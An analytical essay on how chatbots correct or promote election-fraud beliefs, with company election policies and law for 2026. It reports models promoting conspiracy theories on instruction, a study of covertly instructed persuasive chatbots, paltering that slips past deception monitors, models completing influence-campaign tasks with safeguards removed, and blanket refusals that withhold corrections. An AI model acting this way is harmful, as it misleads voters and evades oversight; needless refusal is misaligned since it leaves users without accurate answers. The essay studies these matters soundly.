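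Records of real conversations suggest that politics is a small part of what people discuss with chatbots. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. The share about elections or voting rose above 5% on Election Day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that politics made up 3% to 4% of use in two public collections of chat logs, mostly people looking for information or getting help with writing and documents.

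None of these sources reports how many conversations are about election fraud, so the effect on national belief can only be estimated roughly. Suppose that a quarter of the 8% in Pew's survey asked about fraud, and that each answer lowered belief by 3 points, as in the experiments on committed Republicans. Average belief among all adults would fall by 0.06 points. If each answer lowered belief by 12.9 points, the average would still fall by only about a quarter of a point.

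People also see AI answers without looking for them. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of American adults see such summaries at least sometimes, nearly ten times the share who ask chatbots about the elections, though the 77% covers searches on every subject. A summary doesn't address a person's own reasons for believing a theory, so its effect is probably closer to that of the fact sheet, which lowered belief by about one point. But a small effect on that many people could add up to as much as a large effect on the few who have a full conversation.

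The Reuters Institute reports that 20% of people worldwide trust news from chatbots, including 44% of users and 17% of everyone else. But Haner reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they at least sometimes see information there that they think is inaccurate. People who trust AI change their beliefs more, whether it corrects or misleads them, so the average chatbot user may be easier both to correct and to mislead than the average adult.

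### Who would talk to which chatbot

The experiments assigned people to a language model that either corrected or promoted a conspiracy theory, but people outside a laboratory choose which chatbots to use. Someone who is sure that the 2020 election was stolen has little reason to open a chatbot advertised as a debunker. Its users would probably be people who already doubt the claim or want help arguing with a relative.

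A general-purpose chatbot is likely to reach more believers. The Reuters Institute found that 16% of people on the far left and 15% on the far right use chatbots for news each week, against 10% overall, probably because people at either end follow the news more closely. Those who ask about rigged voting machines will usually get a correction they did not request, since the main chatbots refuted 91% of fraud claims in the June 2026 audit. People without firm loyalties may be harder to reach. In the May poll, only 9% of voters who were undecided about Congress expected to consult a chatbot about candidates, compared with 15% of Democratic backers and 17% of Republican backers.

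Users can also steer a chatbot towards sources they like. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude to find voter guides from well-regarded progressive groups and help her vote strategically, and it did. Someone who believes the 2020 election was fraudulent could likewise ask for the best evidence from groups that dispute the result. The request would be reasonable, but the answer might strengthen the belief.

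People could encounter a chatbot that promotes a conspiracy theory in several ways. Believers might seek out one built to agree with them, but their belief ratings could not rise much. Others might argue with a propagandist's account without knowing it was automated. A company could also secretly instruct a popular chatbot to favour one side, which would reach people who had no interest in the theory.

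### A field experiment on hidden persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the effect of secretly instructing a chatbot to persuade people during ordinary use. They built a chatbot with the usual features and had 3,160 registered voters use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned some participants a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others kept the normal version for eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

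| | Hidden persuasion over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in a hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade participants about basic income. It brought up the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities to mention it.

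Rarity explains only part of the tenfold gap. Among people who received the arguments, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A passing mention is probably a weak argument. Timing may also matter, because participants rated their views straight after the open conversation but often days or weeks after a hidden argument. Among those whose conversations offered an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving the arguments was 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers caution against treating that comparison as causal.

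Participants who used the altered chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased and were less inclined to keep using it, so a company that altered its chatbot more heavily might lose customers.

A chatbot instructed to promote claims of election fraud would probably have even fewer opportunities to do so. Only about 0.7% of conversations on the platform concerned the midterms, whereas 1.8% concerned economic problems and another 4.5% everyday money and work. But basic income is not a conspiracy theory, and the researchers paid people to use the chatbot, so the numbers may not apply to conspiracy theories or to ordinary use. The result also suggests a limit on corrections, since a chatbot that added rebuttals of fraud claims to chats about holidays would presumably achieve as little as one that added the claims.

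### Whether supply was ever the constraint

Election fraud narratives were plentiful before language models could write them. Trump and his allies told stories about suitcases of ballots and vote-switching machines in 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, and tens of millions of people came to believe that the election was stolen. Inventing a false story takes little effort. If anyone who wants such a story can already find one, another thousand articles will make little difference. Demand for the story and whether a trusted leader repeats it matter more.

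Several findings fit this argument. Republican belief that the 2020 election was stolen stayed roughly level while chatbots became common. Trump's 2024 victory changed Republicans' trust in the count, relative to Democrats', about six times as much as an AI-written refutation had. Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that AI is unlikely to shape election results significantly in the near future, and worries more about a steady loss of trust in institutions. The evidence on leaders is only circumstantial, because researchers cannot randomly assign whether a president accepts defeat.

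The best reply is that a tailored conversation, unlike an article, can address one person's doubts. Olejnik points out in *Weaponising AI for political persuasion* that this used to require another person with time and knowledge, whereas a chatbot can do it cheaply, in any language and at any hour. After the Trump and Kirk shootings, a tailored conversation lowered belief in a plot several times as much as a fact sheet did. If tailoring is also more effective for promoting conspiracy theories, it could persuade people who had already heard the standard fraud story and remained unsure.

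Tailoring may still help corrections more than it helps fraud narratives, because it makes it easier to answer each person's reasons. Most generic corrections failed, while fraud narratives spread to tens of millions of people without tailoring. The argument about supply is therefore convincing for articles and posts but much less so for conversations, where the constraint is getting people to take part.

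### A break-even calculation

If one correction lowers belief by *d* points and one promotion raises it by *p* points, then *C* corrections lower total belief by *C* × *d* and *M* promotions raise it by *M* × *p*. The two effects cancel when *M*/*C* = *d*/*p*, so *d*/*p* is the number of promotions needed to offset one correction. The table applies this to the results of Costello and colleagues, except that one row uses the correction effect from the experiments on committed Republicans.

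| Setting | *d* | *p* | Promotions that offset one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o with truth constraint | 10.98 | 4.55 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 | 1.6 |
| Election fraud: committed Republicans corrected, undecided people persuaded | about 3 | 13.6 | 0.2 |
| Election fraud: undecided people only | 5.6 | 13.6 | 0.4 |

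With standard GPT-4o, the two effects are about equal. Combining the least and most favourable ends of both confidence intervals gives a ratio between 0.8 and 1.5, so the data don't show which effect is stronger. The truth constraint raises the ratio to 2.4, with a range of 1.3 to 5.3 by the same rough method. That whole range favours correction, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

The figure of 0.2 would mean that one promotion offsets four or five corrections. It is only an illustration, because the two changes it divides aren't directly comparable. The 3-point drop is relative to a comparison group and comes from Republicans who were about 80% sure of fraud in 2020. The 13.6-point rise comes from part of a group of just 56 undecided people, with no control conversation, and some of their claims may have concerned other elections. Moving a committed believer from 80 to 77 is also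 a different kind of change from moving an undecided person from 55 to 69.

Using only the undecided group avoids most of these problems and gives a break-even figure of 0.4, or about two and a half corrections for each promotion. But the effect of correction in that group could be anywhere from zero to about 11 points, so the break-even figure could be anywhere from zero to 0.8.

GPT-5.2 has no break-even point because instructing it to promote a theory lowered belief by 14 points on average. This makes *p* negative, so attempted promotions add to the corrections. But a propagandist who noticed this would switch to another model.

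Audits give a rough idea of how often chatbots correct false claims and how often they affirm them. In the June 2026 audit, chatbots refuted 273 of 300 English fraud claims and affirmed 4, or about 0.015 affirmations per refutation. That is far below every break-even figure in the table, including the pessimistic 0.2. But in NewsGuard's August 2025 test, which used false claims circulating at the time, leading chatbots repeated the falsehood 35% of the time. Even if all the remaining answers were good corrections, that is about 0.54 false answers per correction, which is above both election figures. These are single answers to testers, not persuasive conversations, and most of NewsGuard's claims were not about election fraud. Still, the balance could easily favour correction for old claims and promotion for new ones.

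Propaganda doesn't fit the calculation well, because one request can produce an article that thousands of people read. In Anthropic's September sample, about 0.002% of conversations, or roughly five out of 250,000, broke its election rules. Those conversations' influence would depend almost entirely on what the users did with the text.

### Posts, later corrections and time

People pass on what they believe, so counting what they post would change the comparison between corrections and promotions. In Study 4, the share of participants willing to share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after a correction, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. Promotion by Claude or Grok raised willingness to share a supporting post by less than 9 points, and neither rise was quite statistically significant. In conversations where the model argued its assigned side,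 correction had about three times as much effect on willingness to post as promotion did. If posts were all that mattered, the break-even figure would be about three promotions per correction, although this estimate is based on mock posts.

Later corrections would also help. In Study 2, people who heard the case for a theory and then a detailed rebuttal ended 3.2 points below their starting level of belief. If a quarter of promotions were followed by such a rebuttal, the average promotion would raise belief by about 8.1 points instead of 11.9, and the break-even figure would rise from 1.1 to 1.6. Promotion would have no net effect on average if about 79% of people received the rebuttal, but that share is unrealistic because the experiment's rebuttals were based on a transcript of the first conversation.

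The calculation also assumes that each conversation has the same effect, no matter how many a person has already had. The field experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because participants whose habits exposed them to more hidden arguments were no more persuaded. If later conversations have less effect, ten promotions aimed at one enthusiast would do less than one aimed at each of ten people.

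The figures are based on beliefs measured immediately after a conversation. Corrections in the 2024 study lasted at least two months, but nobody knows how long a promoted belief lasts without a rebuttal. If half the effect of promotion faded within two months while corrections held, the break-even figure for standard GPT-4o would double to about 2.2, almost as high as under the truth constraint.

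## Rules for models during elections, tested against the evidence

Developers partly determine how much their chatbots correct conspiracy theories and how much they promote them. They decide whether a chatbot answers questions about election fraud, whether it will argue that an election was stolen, and what a paying customer may instruct it to do. Several of the largest companies published rules on these matters for the 2026 elections, and the experiments give at least a rough idea of what each kind of rule achieves.

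### The companies' rules in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid people to use their models to deceive voters. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) bans election interference, attempts to discourage voting, and deception about the origin of AI-generated content. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* bans misleading claims about democratic processes if the purpose is to deceive. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the most specific of the three, bans false or misleading information about election security, conspiratorial narratives meant to target a person or group, and help with disrupting a vote count or its certification. However, ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates this version to 12 November 2026, nine days after the midterms, so an earlier version applied during the campaign.

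The other two companies have published much less on this subject. Meta (2026) describes its rules for political adverts, labels on AI-generated posts and the removal of influence networks, but gives no election rules for its Meta AI chatbot. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers xAI's Grok, has no clause on elections, but it forbids users to fabricate documents or evidence or to impersonate real people deceptively. Those bans would cover a forged memo about illegal ballots, but probably not an essay arguing that the ballots existed.

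For practical questions about voting, the companies mostly rely on Democracy Works, a nonprofit that collects polling places, deadlines and registration rules from state and local officials. ChatGPT shows this information in its answers, and Google does the same in its AI search results and the Gemini app, according to *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026). Claude displays a banner linking to the nonprofit's website. OpenAI and Google also took live vote counts from the Associated Press (AP), and OpenAI states that election officials remain the authority on certified results.

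The companies differ most over what business customers may build. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* allows a campaign to use its models for internal memos, data analysis or a speech that a person will deliver. It forbids campaign chatbots that talk to the public and mass-produced messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, even if a human reviews each message. Anthropic used to ban all campaign and lobbying content, but since September 2025 it has banned only uses that deceive, disrupt democratic processes, or target voters. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that the old ban had got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing.

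This loosening is part of a wider change since 2024, when the companies mostly avoided politics.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No political campaigning | No mass campaign messages or public campaign chatbots; internal campaign work allowed |
| Anthropic | No campaigning or lobbying | Campaign writing allowed; deception banned |
| Google | Gemini and other AI products restricted on elections | Gemini and AI Mode answer election questions |

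Google's earlier restrictions covered both Gemini and AI summaries in search, according to PhoneArena's *Google launches new features for the upcoming U.S. elections, adds AI restrictions*. By June 2026, Google's ordinary search still left AI content out of election results, but Gemini and AI Mode responded to election questions, as Bernard (2026) reports in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*.

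### Declining to answer election questions

Having a chatbot refuse every election question is harder to defend now than it was in 2024. Chatbots then made basic mistakes about voting rules, and there was little evidence that they could correct false beliefs, so refusing was a defensible choice. In the June 2026 audit, the leading models refuted 91% of fraud claims, so a blanket refusal would mostly withhold accurate corrections. Refusing spares the developer embarrassing errors, but people who asked in good faith have to look elsewhere and may end up on a site that tells them the election was rigged.

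The case for declining is stronger when users ask how to vote. Only 55% of the chatbots' Spanish answers on this were accurate and complete, and a voter who relies on a wrong deadline may lose their vote. Opening a link to the official page takes one click. A link works less well as a reply to someone who thinks officials faked the count, since the page is unlikely to address that person's reasons and comes from the officials they suspect.

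Some companies try to reduce errors by having the model search the web. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that, in tests with more than 600 questions about the midterms, Claude Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 searched 95% of the time. These figures measure only how often the models searched. A model that searches might still find a poor source or misreport a good one.

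OpenAI and Anthropic both treat refusals as a fault when they test their models for political bias. Bernard doubts that refusing to discuss a political topic is a symptom of bias, and suspects that the companies are responding to conservative complaints about censorship. He has a point, because a model that refuses everyone treats everyone equally. A difference between the parties in how often a model refuses would show bias, and the models tested with DisElect did refuse right-wing personas more often. The companies would do better to report that difference than to count all refusals as a fault.

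### Refusing to write the narrative

A developer can have its model refuse to argue that an election was stolen and still let it discuss the claim. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 comes close to this. In Study 4 by Costello and colleagues, it argued for conspiracy theories in only 21% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, and its corrections still worked.

Bernard found that Anthropic's election prohibitions were similar to OpenAI's, yet Claude Opus 4.6 promoted conspiracy theories almost every time it was told to. This shows that a reader can't infer a model's behaviour from its developer's policy page. Few of the theories were about elections, however, so the result doesn't show that Anthropic failed to enforce its election rules.

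Election rules for models mostly burden novelists, satirists and people preparing for an argument with a relative, because their requests can look just like a propagandist's. Cartoons or carefully attributed articles would suit some of them, but not a novelist who needs a convincing character who believes a conspiracy theory.

The benefit of refusing depends on what the model refuses. One more article claiming fraud probably changes few beliefs. A conversation that answers a person's own doubts may change more, and it is harder to get elsewhere. Such conversations are also easier to recognise, because someone has to instruct the model to persuade, usually in a system prompt that passes through the developer's computers. A request for an article gives little clue to how its author will use it. If a developer wants to keep refusals few, I would expect refusing persuasive conversations to do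 the most good.

Determined propagandists can switch models, so the rule mainly protects people who use ordinary chatbots, which is still most users.

### Requiring accuracy

The truth constraint has the most direct experimental support of the six rules. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, its arguments for conspiracy theories lost more than half their effect, while its corrections lost little or nothing. Such a rule hinders advocates who depend on invented witnesses far more than honest advocates, who lose very little.

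But the support comes from one experiment with one model, and Costello and colleagues present the instruction as a proof of concept, not as protection against determined misuse. They put it in the system prompt. Outside a laboratory, the deployer writes that prompt, and a deployer who wants to mislead people will leave the instruction out. To prevent this, the developer has to train the model to be accurate or make it put the developer's instructions ahead of the deployer's. Even then the model can be wrong, as models told to be truthful sometimes were in the campaign experiments.

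Paltering is the larger gap. Costello and colleagues warn that it may evade human fact-checkers and automated systems that monitor an AI for deception, because no single sentence is false. Under OpenAI's published principles, ChatGPT is meant to avoid concealing "relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge" users in a particular direction, which describes paltering fairly well. However, OpenAI calls this ChatGPT's default behaviour and gives no test results for it in its election statement.

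A test would not be difficult to design. Researchers could have people read a conversation with a model about the 2020 election lawsuits, then ask them how many cases courts heard on the merits, how many Trump's side won, and whether any could have changed the result. If they did worse than people who had read nothing, the model misled them, even if every sentence passed a fact-check. Researchers could also test a stricter instruction that requires the model to mention the most important fact against its own case. This would presumably weaken honest persuasion too, but nobody knows by how much.

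### Limits on customers who write the system prompt

The experiments support some control over customers, since a few sentences in a system prompt could reverse the direction in which most models moved people. They also suggest that dedicated political chatbots are a greater concern than general-purpose ones. In the field experiment on basic income, a general-purpose chatbot with hidden instructions to persuade had about a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation. A dedicated political chatbot has such conversations routinely, and OpenAI's ban on public campaign chatbots covers that kind of product.

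Anthropic's approach depends more on disclosure. Its November 2026 policy forbids automated messages to voters that conceal their artificial origin, and it requires any chatbot that talks to the public to identify itself as an AI. As far as I can tell, a campaign could use Claude to run a persuasive chatbot that disclosed it was an AI. Telling voters this is respectful, but it protects them only weakly against persuasion. Participants in the promotion experiments knew they were talking to an AI, and their belief still rose. Telling people who wrote the chatbot's instructions, and why, might protect them more. In the experiment on economic misconceptions, a warning that ChatGPT's sources leaned towards the other party made it less persuasive.

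Anthropic's 2025 update singled out voter targeting, and OpenAI also forbids customers to use its models to decide which voters get which message. The evidence supports this rule less than one might expect. In the large British study, personal information about the listener added only 0.4 points to a model's effect. The rule may still be worth having for privacy. Anthropic itself calls such targeting invasive, though the section on democratic processes in its November policy doesn't mention targeting.

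These restrictions make campaigning harder, probably most of all for small campaigns, which can't hire staff to answer every voter. They also affect some voters, who would like to question a candidate's chatbot about the candidate's tax plan. OpenAI says its limits are meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt, which implies that it may relax them.

OpenAI's rule has a gap on claims of election fraud. It defines campaigning as advocacy for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A group whose chatbot argued that the 2020 election was stolen, without urging anyone to vote for anybody, might not count as a campaign, although the definition includes implied advocacy. OpenAI would then have to rely on its rules against deception, and a chatbot that misleads people using only true statements might not break those either. An advantage of the narrow definition is that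 it seems to leave an election office free to run a chatbot that answers rumours.

AI companies can enforce their election rules, but the banned uses mostly move to other models. In January 2024 OpenAI cut off Delphi, a start-up that had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited money supporting a candidate). According to The Verge Today's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*, the super PAC planned to try again with an open-source model.

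### Unrequested counterevidence and later corrections

If someone asks for the best evidence that the 2020 election was stolen, a chatbot could supply what believers cite and add, without being asked, what courts and recounts found. The user may find the addition irritating, but it takes only a few seconds to read. The correction experiments support this practice as long as the additions answer the points the person raised.

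Adding rebuttals where nobody has mentioned fraud looks much less useful, judging by the basic-income experiment. General warnings also look much less useful, judging by the experiment with false health advice.

Correcting users after a model has misled them has stronger evidence behind it, but the companies give it less attention. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, correction more than reversed the effect of a model promoting a conspiracy theory. The 2026 election statements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contain no promise to follow up with users who received a false answer.

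Developers are unusually well placed to correct false claims their chatbots have repeated. A company that stores conversations could find the users to whom its chatbot repeated the false accusation against James Talarico. The next time they opened the app, it could show them a short correction that addressed what they had asked. A newspaper can't tell which readers believed a story it later withdrew. Meta's Community Notes, which let users add context to misleading posts, appear only once contributors who usually disagree have agreed on the wording. This is a sensible protection against partisan notes, but agreement may take a while in the last days of a campaign.

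To correct earlier answers, a developer would have to search private conversations for a political topic, which many users would dislike even for a good purpose. The correction could also be wrong. A user who got a false answer, then a correction, then a retraction of the correction would reasonably stop believing any of them. A developer should probably wait for firm evidence, such as an official record or several independent news reports. The experiments also tested only immediate corrections, so they don't show whether later ones work.

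### Monitoring for organised misuse

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have teams that look for coordinated deception. Anthropic also runs automated classifiers that flag conversations likely to break its rules, and Google combines automated systems with human review. Such monitoring has a clear advantage over refusals because it can take account of behaviour across many requests. A request for the profile of a left-wing resident of some town is harmless on its own, but not when one account makes four hundred of them and then asks for four hundred angry comments about a vote count.

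Rule-breaking is so rare that even a good classifier flags mostly innocent people. In Anthropic's September sample, about five conversations in 250,000 broke its election rules. If a classifier caught all five and wrongly flagged one in every thousand of the others (an invented error rate), reviewers would have to read about 250 innocent conversations to find them. Those users lose some privacy, and a few may lose their accounts by mistake. Looking for patterns across accounts should reduce the problem, since ordinary users rarely work in coordinated groups.

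The threat reports give moderate support for monitoring. They show that the companies catch propagandists, but nobody knows how many they miss. Closing an operation's accounts may also do little to reduce its influence if the operation, like the Russian one, uses ChatGPT mainly for paperwork.

Monitoring may become more important as models become able to act on their own. In Anthropic's tests of autonomous influence campaigns, its latest models refused nearly every task with their safeguards in place. With the safeguards removed, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half, though Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. Anthropic's November policy also bans planting misleading material where AI systems will find it, for example through a network of sites set up to falsely corroborate each other's claims. This tactic would work especially well on a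 chatbot with few reliable sources on a new rumour.

### Between the vote and certification

Every rule so far is easier to apply to the 2020 election than to one held last night. After polls close, officials keep counting mail ballots, checking signatures and comparing totals. Certification, the formal confirmation of the result, can take weeks. Meanwhile, the leader may change for ordinary reasons, news reports may be wrong, and some allegations may be true. A chatbot instructed to side with the announced result would have misled people about the 2018 absentee-ballot fraud in North Carolina.

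The companies' preparations for this period consist mainly of live AP vote counts. Accurate totals are useful, but they don't explain why a candidate's lead disappeared overnight. An honest explanation has to cover which ballots the county counted last and whether anyone had expected those voters to favour the other side. A chatbot that gives only the new total may well make people who saw the lead disappear more suspicious.

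Telling a model to be accurate isn't enough when it has no reliable information, as the errors about Kirk and Talarico show. But after the 2024 attempt on Trump's life, a model that urged caution still weakened belief in a plot, so a chatbot can make people less sure of a new rumour without calling it false.

A chatbot can often separate two questions that a fraud narrative combines, whether something went wrong and whether it changed the result. Suppose a candidate leads by 12,000 votes and a video seems to show officials accepting 400 invalid ballots. Even if the video were genuine and all 400 votes had gone to the leader, removing them would leave a lead of 11,600. The chatbot can explain this without deciding whether the video is real. It should also give the time of the count, because the lead may shrink to 300 by the evening, and 400 invalid ballots could then change the result.

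This arithmetic doesn't help with claims with no upper limit, such as an allegation that machines switched votes across a whole state. The chatbot's best available answer may be to explain that most votes leave a paper record, say when officials will check it, and add that nobody has yet produced evidence of switching. If officials have not finished checking, the chatbot should make that clear.

Stricter refusals are easier to justify between the vote and certification than at other times. Meta blocks new political adverts in the last week of a campaign because, in its view, there may not be enough time to contest new claims. Its restriction covers only that week, but the same reasoning applies at least as well after the vote, when a false story could lead people to threaten election workers or put pressure on the officials who have to certify. For those few weeks, a developer could have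 its model decline to write one-sided claims of fraud in an election that officials are still counting, while continuing to answer questions. People with a real complaint would lose little if the model still helped them report a problem, request a recount or find a lawyer.

### Who decides what is true

These rules give private companies a good deal of influence over what people read about contested elections, and people can reasonably object to that. A handful of developers serve most users. They make mistakes, have commercial interests, and can be pressured by governments. Bernard describes pressure from both sides in 2026. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, urged the companies to do more against deceptive election content, while critics on the right accused them of building models biased against conservatives. Opinion also shifts, and a model trained in 2020 to refute the idea that COVID-19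 had escaped from a laboratory would have been too confident.

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) addressed this objection in *Truthful AI*. They worried that AI systems would one day tell personalised falsehoods to millions of people, and that laws and norms against lying would fail to prevent it, because these often depend on an intention to deceive and it is unclear whether a machine has intentions. They therefore proposed judging a system by what it states rather than what it believes. If regulators asked only that an AI believe its own statements, developers would have an incentive to build systems that sincerely believed convenient falsehoods.

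Since no system can avoid every error, their standard forbids only "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. A chatbot would violate it by claiming that Trump had won most of his 2020 lawsuits, but not by giving a reasonable though mistaken account of a count still in progress. Paltering would probably not violate it either, as long as each statement was judged separately.

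Evans and colleagues suggested two kinds of institution to apply the standard. Adjudication bodies would rule on particular statements when someone challenged them, and certification bodies would check whether a system was reliably truthful. Industry or government could set these up. They were concerned that political interests could capture such bodies and use them for censorship or propaganda, or that the official view of what is true could become fixed and stop improving. They therefore wanted the rules to target only egregious untruths, adjudicators to avoid relying heavily on earlier rulings, and AI systems to remain free to propose unconventional theories.

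Political capture is a real danger when adjudicators rule on claims of election fraud. If the current US administration appointed them, they might rule that a chatbot was negligent for *denying* that there was fraud in the 2020 election. This seems to me a strong reason to keep any such body independent of the government whose elections it rules on.

Leaving everything to the user doesn't remove the developer's influence, though. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 behaved so differently because their developers had trained them differently, whether or not either company was thinking about conspiracy theories. Presenting both sides of every claim as equal is also a position, and for the 2020 lawsuits it would be an inaccurate one. The practical question is how to limit developers' power and make their mistakes visible.

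If a chatbot attributes a finding to a particular judge or recount, the user can check it instead of taking the company's word. This works only if the citations are right, and in the Brennan Center's test they weren't always. For people who distrust judges, a chatbot might cite the eight conservatives who reviewed Trump's lawsuits.

Calibrated wording, which is as confident as the evidence allows, reduces the harm when the developer turns out to be wrong. Readers can check statements such as "Courts examined this and found no evidence" or "officials have not finished investigating", and the company doesn't need an opinion to make them. Too much caution is also a problem. Google's *We’re committed to supporting democratic processes around the world* promises a range of perspectives when someone asks for an opinion, which is sensible for abortion or taxes. But whether officials in Georgia counted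 the ballots correctly is a question of fact, and Gemini hedged on 18% of fraud claims in the June audit.

Treating the parties equally should mean applying the same standard of evidence to each, even if one is corrected more often. Before each launch, Anthropic measures whether Claude responds to prompts from different political viewpoints with equal depth and engagement, and its models scored 95% and 96% in 2026. This is a good test for arguments about policy, but on factual claims it could reward false balance, because there is less to say in an accurate account of the evidence for a stolen election in 2020 than in one of the evidence against. A fairer test would pair fraud claims that are about equally weak, such as the claims that Democrats stole the 2020 election and that Trump and Elon Musk rigged the 2024 one. A fair model should reject both about equally firmly. In the November 2024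 audit, chatbots were less firm about the 2024 claim, but it was only weeks old at the time.

Outside audits are probably the most important reply, because the others rely on what the company says about itself. Anthropic has published its even-handedness test and data so that others can repeat the test, and it is working with three outside organisations on a review of how its models handle free expression. The most informative election audits in 2026 came from groups the developers had not chosen, such as the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and the Brennan Center. Such audits would be even more useful if developers gave auditors access to the ordinary apps, kept old model versions available for retesting, and disclosed changes to their system prompts.

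These replies don't fully answer the objection. They leave the objection fairly weak when a developer only stops its own model from asserting clear falsehoods, since people can still say and publish what they like. It is stronger against rules that stop people from using a model to write up their own views, because models are becoming an ordinary writing tool for many people.

### Election law that reaches chatbots

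Brazil has gone furthest in regulating what a chatbot may tell voters. In March 2026 its Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which writes the country's detailed election rules, barred chatbots from recommending, ranking or giving opinions on candidates in the October general election, even when a user asks. Six months before the vote, chatbots were still answering the question "who is the best candidate?", according to The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026).

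A ban on recommending candidates is more sensible than a refusal to discuss elections, because the chatbot can still explain how electronic voting works or why a fraud claim is false. But the ban does little about fraud narratives, which need not recommend anyone.

Other Brazilian rules cover AI-generated campaign material. Richter (2026), in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*, reports that the electoral court unanimously banned posts of altered content from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. Campaigns must label any images or audio that they make or alter with AI, and a candidate who uses deepfakes can lose their registration or their seat, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Election A.I. Rules Tighten but Leave Key Gaps*.

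The court has partly avoided judging what is true. In a case about fake celebrity endorsements, which used manipulated speech from Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and others, TSE (2026) held that the deepfake ban applies even without proof that the material could mislead voters. A justice quoted in TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026) explained that the ban on using bots to boost content also covers true content. Such rules are easier to apply quickly and harder for a government to use to impose its own version of events, but they also prohibit some harmless jokes and accurate messages.

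The European Union relies more on disclosure. Article 50 of its AI Act requires developers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. It also requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose that the material is artificial. The Act classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which would probably include a campaign's persuasive chatbot. Article 50 does not require a chatbot's answers to be true, and it has the same weakness as Anthropic's disclosure rule.

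In the United States, state laws against deceptive election content must comply with the First Amendment, which protects much false political speech. California's AB 2839 banned the knowing distribution of certain deceptive AI-generated election material. For fakes that showed election officials or voting equipment, the ban lasted until 60 days after the vote, so it would have covered much of the period before certification. In August 2025 a federal judge struck the law down in *Kohls v. Bonta* because it restricted speech based on its content and the state had less restrictive ways to pursue its aim. The judge also blocked a companion law that required large platforms to remove such material, because it conflicted with the federal statute protecting websites from liability for their users' posts.

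California's requirement that companies attach data on an image's origin is different because it leaves people free to publish the image. Both approaches deal with generated content. It is less clear whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's own answers to the same extent, and courts would probably have to decide that if a state tried to regulate them.

Federal bills would not fill the gap soon. OpenAI supports two of them. One would ban knowingly distributing deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates, and the other would have the Election Assistance Commission write voluntary guidelines for election offices. Bernard points out that neither appears to place any burden on the companies whose models produce the content.
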